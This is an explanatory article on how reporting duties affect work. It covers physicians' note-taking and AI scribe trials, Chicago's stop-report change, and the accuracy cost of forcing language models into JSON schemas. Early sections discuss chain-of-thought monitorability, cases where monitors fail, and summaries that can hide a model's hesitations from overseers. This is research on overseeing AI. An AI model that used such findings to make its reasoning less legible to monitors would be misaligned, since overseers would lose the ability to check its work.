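# When reporting requirements degrade the work being overseen, for humans and AI agents

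## What a reporting requirement is and how its cost is measured

A reporting requirement is a standing duty on whoever does a task to give someone else an account of it. A doctor who must write a note for every visit has this duty, as does a coding agent (AI software that writes and runs programs) that must state its progress after each step. The purpose is to let someone check the work, or step in, without watching all of it. Reporting takes time and attention that the work also needs, so the requirement can change the work, for worse or for better.

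The worker is the person or AI agent that does the task and owes the report. The overseer is the person, body or AI system that receives the report and can act on it. A private diary is not a report, because no overseer receives it.

An AI agent is a language model put to work in repeated steps. A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, having learned from a huge body of writing what tends to follow what. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the loop that turns this program into an agent. A surrounding program supplies the context, the model acts through tools such as a command line, and the cycle repeats until someone or something decides that the task is done. In many agent frameworks, that decision depends partly on the model's own signal, so the overseer may be a few lines of code that stop the run when the model outputs "completed".

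### Four kinds of record

An automatic log requires no extra work from the worker, because the surrounding system records what happens, such as each command with its time and result. People who know about the log can still behave differently. Reactivity is researchers' term for a change in behaviour caused by being observed or by being asked to report.

Wang and colleagues could usually work out how far a customer-service agent had got, without looking at its own report, by replaying the logged conversation in a fresh copy of the system and checking the resulting state. They could not distinguish an agent that was still gathering information from one that was ready to act, because neither had changed anything yet. Intentions and reasons don't show up in a log until somebody acts on them, so overseers ask the worker about them.

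A concurrent report is one that the worker makes during the task, such as a progress tag or a running commentary. It interrupts the work. A language model's report also stays in the text from which the model produces its next step, so a mistaken report can affect later steps. An after-the-fact report comes once the task, or a stage of it, is over. It can't disturb the stage it covers, though a worker who expects it may prepare for it. For example, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked a model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after it had answered. This takes extra computing only when somebody wants a closer look.

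A reporting requirement can also ask the worker to justify a decision, either during the task or after it. The worker then has to defend a choice as well as describe it. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested such a requirement with doctors who were ordering antibiotics for respiratory infections. An alert summarised the guideline and asked for a written reason, which would go into the patient's record for other clinicians to see. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." If the doctor cancelled the order, no reason was required. Because this kind of requirement applies to only one option, it influences the decision even if nobody ever reads the reasons.

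### A demanded rationale and a model's working text

The chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, resembles a concurrent report, but whether it is one depends on where it comes from.

Before the current generation of models, people usually got a chain of thought by adding "think step by step" to the question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training has shaped this text, like any other answer, to look helpful and harmless. The overseer should therefore read it as a rationale produced on request.

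Reasoning models are different because their developers train them to write at length before answering, and reward them for the final answer, usually without grading the text that led there. This training keeps whatever text helps the model get the answer right. Korbak and colleagues compare that text to working memory, and the comparison fits how the models are built. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result that forms near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text.

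A fair test of how much a reporting requirement degrades a reasoning model's work leaves the model's working text alone and adds or removes a separate duty to explain. If an experimenter instead stops the model from writing its working text and its score on hard problems collapses, the drop shows how much the model needed that text. It doesn't measure the effect of a reporting requirement, because nobody had asked the model for a report.

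The distinction is less clear on easy tasks, where a model may write out steps it does not need. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts text that takes part in the computation with text that rationalises an answer the model has already reached. A reader can't always tell the two apart from the text alone.

Text that a worker needs to reach an answer is only incidentally a report, even when an overseer reads it. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) include cases in which the model demonstrably needed the text to reach its answer and monitoring still failed. As a remedy, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes explicitly training models to make their working text more useful to a monitor. The working text of a model trained this way is partly a report, because it is also meant to inform the monitor.

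The text users see on screen may also be further from the model's working text than it appears. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal computation, the raw text it writes, the summary a provider may release in place of that text, and the explanation shown in the interface. A summary can leave out hesitations and reversals that would have shown an overseer how shaky the answer was.

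### The formula

The reporting cost is what the requirement takes away from performance on the task itself:

reporting cost = performance without the requirement − performance with it, all else equal

Suppose a coding agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without reporting, and 54 of the same 100 when it must also write a status line after every step. The reporting cost is 6 percentage points, which is a 10% loss relative to the agent's original success rate. If the agent had completed 63 tasks with the status line, the cost would be minus 3 points, because the requirement improved the work. Both positive and negative costs occur in practice. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one model's success rate on online shopping tasks fell from 42.8% to 36.3% when it had to estimate its progress before each action, but rose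 to 47.3% when examples annotated with hindsight guided the estimates.

Most of the difficulty in measuring this cost is in keeping "all else equal", which has to cover time and computing as well as the task. A doctor who keeps up the standard of care by finishing notes at ten in the evening shows no loss of performance, but has worked longer to achieve it. Similarly, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax. A finding of "no loss of quality" is therefore incomplete without the hours or computing used.

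### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing performance before and after a reporting requirement, the obvious way to measure its cost, can be badly misleading, as Chicago shows. From 1 January 2016, the city's police officers had to complete an Investigatory Stop Report after every street stop. The new form was much longer than the old one, which DNAinfo (2016) described as an index-card-sized "contact card" that took a few minutes. In *Gun Violence in Chicago, 2016*, Kapustin, Ludwig and colleagues (2017) found that officers recorded over 80% fewer stops that January than in the previous November. The monthly figure fell from an average above 50,000 to roughly 10,000.

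Kapustin and colleagues conclude that the cause of the drop is unclear. The new paperwork may have contributed, but other things changed at about the same time. On 24 November 2015, a video came out of an officer fatally shooting a teenager, Laquan McDonald, and on 7 December the US Department of Justice announced an investigation of the police department. The new form was part of an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, that also introduced an independent evaluation of police practice. A state law that took effect on the same day as the form required officers to record each stop and hand out a receipt.

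Cassell and Fowles (2018), in *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike?*, are much more confident. They hold the agreement responsible, estimate that the missing stops led to about 245 additional killings in 2016, and want the city to scrap the form or at least simplify it. Yet they also date the start of the decline in stops to around December 2015, before officers had to fill in the new form. Officers may have been anticipating the form, but they may equally have been reacting to the video, and a single before-and-after change can't separate the two explanations.

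The measure of performance is also questionable. Stops are counted from police records, so a stop that an officer made but never recorded looks the same as one that never happened. Fewer stops also may not mean worse policing. Kapustin and colleagues note that New York's police cut reported stops by 97% between 2011 and 2015 while homicides there continued their long decline.

Chicago's difficulty in separating the effect of reporting from other causes is fairly typical. Organisations tend to impose reports where something has already gone wrong, and they usually make other changes at the same time. People then credit the new form with some recovery that would probably have come anyway if the problem was at its peak, or blame the form if the problem was still growing.

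Slow trends do the same damage but are harder to notice. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* (Naci and Soumerai, 2016) uses the term "history bias" for events outside a policy that change the outcome the policy was supposed to change. One of its cases is a 2004 British scheme that paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. Studies with only a couple of measurements on each side of the start date appeared to show a benefit. A study with 84 monthly measurements on 400,000 patients showed that treatment of high blood pressure had already been rising slowly, and that the scheme made no detectable difference. Cochrane EPOC, which advises on reviews of health services research, strongly discourages reviewers from including before-and-after studies that lack a comparison group.

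A randomised trial supplies that group by assigning the requirement at random, so other influences affect both sides about equally. In the antibiotic experiment, inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7% among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who did not. A before-and-after study of the first group would have credited the requirement with the full drop of 17.5 percentage points. Persell and colleagues suspect that everybody prescribed less because they knew they were in a study, or that the clinicians, who all worked in one practice, influenced each other.

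The justifications may still have worked, because with only 28 clinicians the trial could not rule out that the requirement halved or doubled the odds of a prescription. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that a larger trial by the same group found a reduction of 7.0 points, well under half of what the pilot's before-and-after figure suggested.

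The comparison can be controlled even more closely with AI agents. An experimenter can run the same model on the same task with and without the requirement, as often as the budget allows. People learn from the first attempt or get tired, but nothing carries over between an agent's runs unless the experimenter saves it. A paired comparison helps only if the requirement is the only difference. Wang and colleagues compared two set-ups on the same tasks and found that the completion rate was 13.0 points lower in the one with progress markers. However, the set-ups also had different rules for ending a session, and 22.7% of the runs with markers stopped because a marker was missing. The burden of reporting and the stopping rule may each account for part of the drop, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects.

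### What happened to the work, and what did the overseer learn?

Many studies of reporting requirements answer only one of these two questions. The antibiotic pilot counted prescriptions and checked that patients came to no harm, but did not test what other clinicians learned from the justifications in the record. Without measuring what readers learn, we can't tell whether a loss of 6 points is worth accepting. A requirement can also be worthwhile purely because it improves the work, even if the overseer learns little.

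For AI systems, OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict the properties of an agent's behaviour that it is looking for. Meeting this standard takes more than giving the monitor something to read. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models another model's analyses of security flaws in code, together with the code, the working text, the final answer and the correct answer. The jury's verdicts on one model matched those of human experts 42% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict, without reading anything, would have matched 53% of the time.

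## Time taken from the task

The simplest way for a reporting requirement to degrade work is to use up time. If the length of the working day is fixed, then:

time left for the task = working day − time spent reporting − (number of switches × time lost per switch)

The last term is included because people rarely resume a task exactly where they left it. A doctor who turns to the screen mid-conversation has to remember what the patient was saying, find the right box, type, and then return to the conversation. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients and spends five minutes on each note. The notes take 100 minutes. If the doctor also switches between patient and screen four times a visit and loses 15 seconds each time, the switching adds another 20 minutes.

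Time lost to reporting doesn't necessarily make the work worse. A worker who is short of time can do each case faster, take fewer cases, or work longer, like the doctor finishing notes at ten in the evening. Some overloaded workers instead save time on the report by recording checks they never made.

Medicine is the best place to study how reporting takes time from the task. Researchers have timed doctors at work, analysed the time stamps in their software and, recently, run randomised trials that reduce how much doctors have to write.

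### How much of a doctor's day goes on the record

The best-known figures come from *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), for which Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues observed 57 US doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics for 430 hours. Twenty-one of the doctors also kept diaries of their after-hours work. The 57 doctors spent 27.0% of their time face to face with patients and 49.2% on electronic records and desk work, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Electronic Health Records Devouring Physicians' Time, Study Finds* (2016).

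Doctors use the record partly to read test results and answer patients' messages, which is part of care. So people often overstate the burden of reporting by quoting the result as two hours of paperwork for every hour of care.

Newer data separate documentation from total time in the record. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, used software time stamps from five US academic health systems. Before getting any help with their notes, one group of 1,809 clinicians spent 7.36 hours in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled appointments. A little over a third of that time, 2.68 hours, went on documentation. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports a lower national figure for total record use, nearly 6 hours.

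Doctors do much of their record work in their own time. In the five health systems, about three and a half of the seven hours of record work for every eight hours of appointments fell outside the schedule. *QuickStats* (2021), which gives official US figures, reports that 91.0% of office-based doctors documented care outside office hours in 2019, and about a third did so for more than two hours a day.

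The effect of switching is harder to measure. Leafloor, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Time is of the essence*, shadowed hospital doctors in training and logged 17,714 events in 516 hours, or one every 105 seconds. In *Participant observation of time allocation, direct patient contact and simultaneous activities*, hospital internists started something new about every four minutes, and documentation was the most frequent activity. Doctors therefore have many chances to lose track of what they were doing, but these counts don't measure how much time or accuracy they lose with each switch, so the last term of the formula remains a guess.

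Observation also can't show how doctors would use the time if they had it back. Finding out requires relieving them of the writing.

### What happened when software drafted the notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then checks and corrects. The note is still required, so a trial of a scribe compares writing a note with correcting one, and the time saved is only part of the time the note takes. A human scribe can save more. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the field, describes an emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

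The medical journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in 2025. The larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual practice, for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so the software accounts for only a little over half of that gain.

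Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5%. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The savings were small partly because doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. The saving looks far bigger in simulated consultations, where everybody uses the tool as intended. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter by hand and 11.2% with a scribe.

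More surprisingly, the UCLA doctors whose scribe saved them almost no time improved about as much on burnout as those with the other scribe. On a scale from 10 to 50 covering burnout and working conditions, scores improved by 2.7 points with Nabla and 2.8 with DAX, relative to the control group. Perhaps a scribe mainly relieves the strain of listening and composing a note at once, in which case the switching term matters more than the minutes saved. Doctors may also have given more cheerful answers because they had just received a new tool. The trial can't separate these explanations because everyone knew who had a scribe, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the effect.

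*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the second trial, at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 clinicians got a scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison. They used it for a median of 71% of notes, much more than the UCLA doctors did. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes a day. The main burnout measure dropped by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

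The saving in after-hours work was less certain. The trial team first estimated it at about half an hour a day, but when they excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the estimate fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two scribes with 160 clinicians at Duke University, which also found little change in evening work. Burnout fell with both scribes, but the trial had no group without a scribe, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the software caused.

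Clinicians' estimates of the time AI scribes save them are unreliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, most clinicians reported spending hours less each week on records after work. According to the software logs, even the heaviest users spent an average of only 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes. Burnout did not change significantly.

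The drafts also contain mistakes. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The Wisconsin team sampled 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* covers a vendor-neutral study in which AI-generated notes scored below clinician-written ones for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor quoted in the article, complains that reviewing the notes now takes up the time saved. Clinicians who check drafts less carefully will save more time, so a scribe can look efficient in a trial partly because its users let errors through.

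None of these three trials was designed to measure whether patients received better treatment or became healthier. The closest outcome listed for the Wisconsin trial was whether patients had a follow-up within two weeks, and the UCLA researchers call for longer studies that look at quality of care. The trials are good evidence that writing notes takes up doctors' time and reasonable evidence that it wears them down, but it is still unclear whether it makes them worse at medicine.

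### Where the saved minutes went

The time doctors spend writing notes harms patients only if doctors would otherwise spend some of it on care. The largest study suggests that they put only part of the time they get back into care. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. Relative to the others, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per 8 scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall. Their after-hours work didn't change significantly, and they saw about half a patient more per week.

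Rotenstein and colleagues suspect that some of the time went into other record work, such as answering messages and checking notes, though they didn't measure this. Their study wasn't randomised, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. The unadjusted figures also call for some caution, because adopters' documentation time fell by less than 7 minutes and the rest of the gap came from a rise of about the same size among everyone else.

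The time savings look too small to explain why clinicians like scribes as much as they do. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says the minutes saved are unlikely to account fully for the fall in burnout that other studies have found.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), a small study from Singapore, suggests that documentation takes clinicians' attention as well as their time. Observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, some with an AI scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Consultations didn't get significantly shorter, but the share of time in which the clinician made eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27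 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

This is the most direct evidence that note-taking displaces part of the task itself, as well as taking up the doctor's evening. It comes from nine experienced users of a tool their own hospital had built, without random assignment, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The Wisconsin team interviewed 20 patients, who similarly described clinicians as more attentive and more open to discussing other concerns. None of these studies tested whether more eye contact helps doctors notice things, though it may well do so.

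### Notes stayed long after the billing rules loosened

Scribes make the documentation requirement easier for doctors to meet. The United States tried the more obvious remedy of requiring less. Insurers there pay more for complex visits, and doctors used to justify the higher rate by documenting a set number of points about the patient's history and physical examination. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* explains that from 1 January 2021 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that oversees the main public insurance schemes, let doctors choose the billing level based on the time they spent or the complexity of their decisions. If the old rule made notes long, notes should have become shorter after the change.

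Nate Apathy and colleagues found "no meaningful changes" on average in note length or time spent on records after the billing code updates, according to Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022). *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) found that notes were still growing, although around 40% of clinicians had shortened theirs. The study covered 1.7 billion notes and was published by Epic Research, an arm of a records-software company. The average note grew from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, while the time spent writing notes fell by 11.1%.

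*Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, which followed 18,392 doctors, found that documentation time was already drifting down before the new rule. It ended up between 6.6 and 16.2 seconds lower per visit, depending on the specialty, and some or all of that fall may be the earlier trend continuing rather than an effect of the rule.

Shorter notes don't necessarily take less time, either. *I had not time to make it shorter* examined 130,079 doctors in the first months of 2021 and found 22,440 who had shortened their notes. Only 6,793 of them had also cut the time they spent writing. Condensing a note takes work, while a template can fill a page in seconds. An editorial described in Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) argues that length and time are both imperfect measures of burden, so the rule may have spared doctors some mental effort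 that neither measure would capture.

In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, a survey of 85 primary care doctors, 84% said that after the coding changes they spent less time and effort on the review of systems, the note's checklist of symptoms by body part. But 56% noticed no difference for the history and examination, which the changes also targeted, and 27% said the assessment and plan, where the doctor sets out the reasoning, now took more effort. That extra effort may come from documenting the complexity of decisions to justify the bill, but the survey can't confirm this.

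Habit probably explains part of the failure. A researcher on Apathy's study, writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that doctors develop their note-writing style over years and may need time to change it. Doctors also write for other readers, who still need information after the insurer stops asking for it. The next doctor needs to know what the last one found and why they chose a treatment. Patients read their notes too, and those interviewed in Wisconsin said that the scribe's notes helped them understand what to do between visits. If treatment goes wrong, a court may rely on the note to establish what happened.

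The best defence of the time that notes take is that they can help colleagues and patients. Five minutes of writing may save a colleague ten minutes of questions or prevent a dangerous prescription, and studies that time only the writer will miss these benefits. But a longer note isn't necessarily more useful. Healthcare Dive cites research linking longer notes to repetition and "information overload", which makes it harder for clinicians to use the record when they decide on care.

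Scribes could make that problem worse, because they let clinicians produce longer notes with little extra effort. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time documenting and produced longer notes, although the emergency medicine review includes a hospital where notes got shorter. If notes do get longer, the time the writer saves has to be weighed against the extra time later readers spend on them. None of the three trials measured that reading time.

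## Solving and formatting at once in language models

A doctor's report takes minutes out of a working day, while a language model's report can affect the solution itself, because the model produces both in one stream of tokens, the small pieces of text that make up its answer. The report also uses part of the token limit, the maximum length the operator allows for one answer.

AI systems often have to report in a set format so that other software can read the result. The format is usually JSON, a notation that puts each item in a named field. A schema specifies which fields the answer must have and what each may contain. A coding agent might have to fill in "action", "reason" and "result" after every step.

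Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss that such a structure causes:

format tax = performance in free text − performance in the prescribed structure

This tax comes from one particular reporting requirement. In most of the experiments, the model writes out its steps with or without the required structure, so the tax measures how much the structure degrades the work and excludes any harm from explaining it.

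### Requesting a structure and enforcing it

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. The model may make a formatting mistake, and a single missing bracket can make the answer unreadable to the software.

Constrained decoding prevents output that breaks the required schema. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate software, the decoder, picks one. A constrained decoder first blocks tokens that would break the schema, then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. If the right token has a probability of 60%, a wrong but well-formed token 20% and a malformed token 20%, blocking the malformed token raises the right token's probability to 60/80, or 75%.

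Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give a general proof of this in *Constrained Decoding*. If the model has finished its reasoning and the schema permits the correct answer, blocking invalid tokens can't make that answer less likely. The proof doesn't cover reasoning that the model still has to write inside the structure. In that case, the schema may block good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones, so it can make the correct answer either more or less likely.

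The order of the fields alone can make a model's answers much worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments started this line of research, tested models on joining the last letters of several words. With the provider's JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not help it reach the answer.

Prescribing the fields mattered more than asking for JSON. In tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% on grade-school maths when it answered in free text, 74.7% when asked for JSON of any kind, and 49.3% when told which fields to use. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the model to a short list of possible answers.

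### How widespread the loss is

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they made 144 comparisons on the three reasoning subjects, covering every combination of model, subject and format, with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy was significantly worse in 72 comparisons and significantly better in 4.

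Some of the apparent loss came from the scoring. When the researchers first scored the maths answers with fixed rules, the average loss was 10.1 points. They checked by hand and found that the rules missed correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the original maths loss therefore came from misread answers, which is a good reason to be wary of other studies that rely on automatic extraction.

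The writing got worse too. The researchers tested writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and also had the judge score a version without the markup, in case the markup itself had lowered the scores. Removing it made little difference. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost 6.8 points with the markup left in and 7.8 with it removed.

The four closed models, available only through their developers' services, did better. The oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points on average when asked in the prompt to use a structure. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano clearly improved on logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made them work through the clues more methodically. These three results show that a format tax isn't inevitable, though Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the models largely avoided it because of specific training or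 something else.

### Does the loss come from the request or the decoder?

In the open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting a format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared identical prompts with and without constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can pick. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it even without constrained decoding. Averaged over the reasoning tasks, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the format request alone, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added. The request therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 percentage points lost.

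Models may lose accuracy because they write out less of their reasoning. In 71% of cases, the structured answer was shorter than the same model's free-form answer to the same question. Correct answers became wrong least often when the two were about the same length, and most often when the structured answer was much shorter or much longer.

Asking for a structured format changes the answers even of models that lose no accuracy. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked for one-word answers to questions with no wrong answer, such as naming a colour. Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always chose it when answering in JSON. Overall, the models' answers became more alike, and enforcing the format in the decoder added almost nothing to the effect.

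In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, Verma (2026) instead attributes the loss to the decoder, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, also found a large loss with constrained decoding when a model small enough to run on a personal device turned meeting requests into calendar entries. The model produced valid JSON every time in both set-ups, but 91.5% of its entries were correct when the prompt requested the structure and 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted.

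Ray's result is clear evidence that a well-formed report can be wrong, but weaker evidence against blocking tokens itself. If the model was already producing valid JSON every time, the decoder should have had very little to block, so enforcing the format may have changed something else, such as the order or spacing of the fields.

The results also depend on how researchers score answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. They marked unreadable answers as wrong, which favored constrained decoding because it keeps answers in the expected format. Lee and colleagues removed that advantage by accepting a correct answer in any format. Both teams still attribute most of the gap between free text and JSON to the prompt.

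### A schema that resembles an oversight form

Most of these schemas are tiny, often with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. An overseer would probably want more detail. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a schema much closer to a real oversight form. The model had to fill in every field, which meant restating the problem, classifying it, estimating its difficulty, listing the known and unknown values, describing its approach and the likely pitfalls, checking every step, and suggesting another way to verify the result.

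A long form could lower accuracy because of the extra content or because of the notation. To separate the two, Fan wrote a version that required the same content in ordinary prose under headings. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths collection, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Simple step-by-step answer | Form's content in prose | Form in JSON |
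|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Taken at face value, the results show that Haiku lost 8 points to the extra content and another 28 to the JSON, while Sonnet lost almost nothing. Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks in the table, however, because it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long-form test. Fan attributes these scores to a change in the provider's service. That may be right, but Sonnet's scores with shorter forms stayed stable, so a real weakness with long forms is hard to rule out.

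Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a net loss of seven. A gap of this size could be chance (p = 0.092), so it is only weak evidence that very capable models also lose accuracy to formatting when the problems are hard enough.

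### Cut-off answers and competition for capacity

A form can lower a model's score because the model runs out of tokens. If the answer field comes last and the model hits the token limit while filling in the earlier fields, it gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. Verma shows that this effect can be large even without a form. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on grade-school maths with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it finished almost every answer and scored 93.2%.

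This explains most of Haiku's collapse. Under Fan's original limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers were cut off. Raising the limit changed the result dramatically:

| Token limit for Haiku's JSON answers | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With the highest token limit, Haiku scored 4.7 points below its free-text score, rather than 36.2 points below. The 28-point gap between prose and JSON is therefore a poor estimate of how much the notation lowers a model's score when it has enough tokens. Sonnet was less likely to reach the limit because it writes much less. On problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

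*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models reason about people's preferences, has a similar result. One model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 74.7% when it had to answer in JSON, and to 71.1% when it also had to supply evidence. Increasing the token limit from 2,048 to 3,072 raised accuracy by 7.8 points, more than the 6.1 points lost to the two requirements.

GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even though none of its answers to Fan's form hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit barely helped. Fan attributes the loss to formatting and reasoning competing for the same limited capacity. While it works on the problem, the model also has to keep track of open brackets, field names and the type of value each field accepts. A model can do both when the problem is easy for it, but not when the problem is already difficult.

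The errors fit this explanation to some extent. Fan examined 81 answers that were right in free text and wrong in the long JSON form. Haiku most often left out part of the reasoning, while GPT-4o more often used a sound method but made arithmetic mistakes. But nobody looked inside the models, so "capacity" is a label for whatever runs short, and a simpler explanation also fits. GPT-4o mini used 852 tokens on average to fill in the form, against 752 for a free answer. If much of the form's text restated and classified the problem, less was left for solving it.

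Accuracy fell most, from 60% to 10%, when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a tool call, which is how agents pass instructions to other software. The model made the call without writing any working first. When the tool was optional, the model mostly ignored it and scored 57%.

### Why the findings on Haiku 4.5 conflict

Lee and colleagues found no format tax in Haiku 4.5, while Fan found one of the largest on record. Their maths tests differed in at least three ways:

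| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | About 25 fields |
| Problems | 500 competition problems | 100 from the hardest level |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 in the main test |
| Haiku's change in JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Fan's other runs show that the large loss occurs only when the form is long, the problems are hard and the token limit is low. When Fan cut the form to the two fields that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 90.3% on the hard problems, slightly above its free-text score in the same batch. With the long form on grade-school problems, it scored 96.0% with or without JSON. With the long form on hard problems and four times the token limit, it lost 4.7 points. The two papers are compatible, and an operator who wants a long report from Haiku should start by raising the token limit.

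Similar differences help explain the most prominent null result. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The schema had only two fields, with reasoning first. On three of the eight tasks, GPT-4o already scored 94% or more in free text.

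Some of the tests were also too small to detect a moderate effect. On 40 questions about running computer networks, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON. Yuan and colleagues counted this as no effect, because with so few questions an 8-point difference could easily be chance. Their study is good evidence that a short, sensible schema does little harm to a capable model on familiar tasks, but we can't infer from it how a 25-field form would affect performance on hard ones. The smaller models they tested were more sensitive, with format effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

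### Solving first and formatting second

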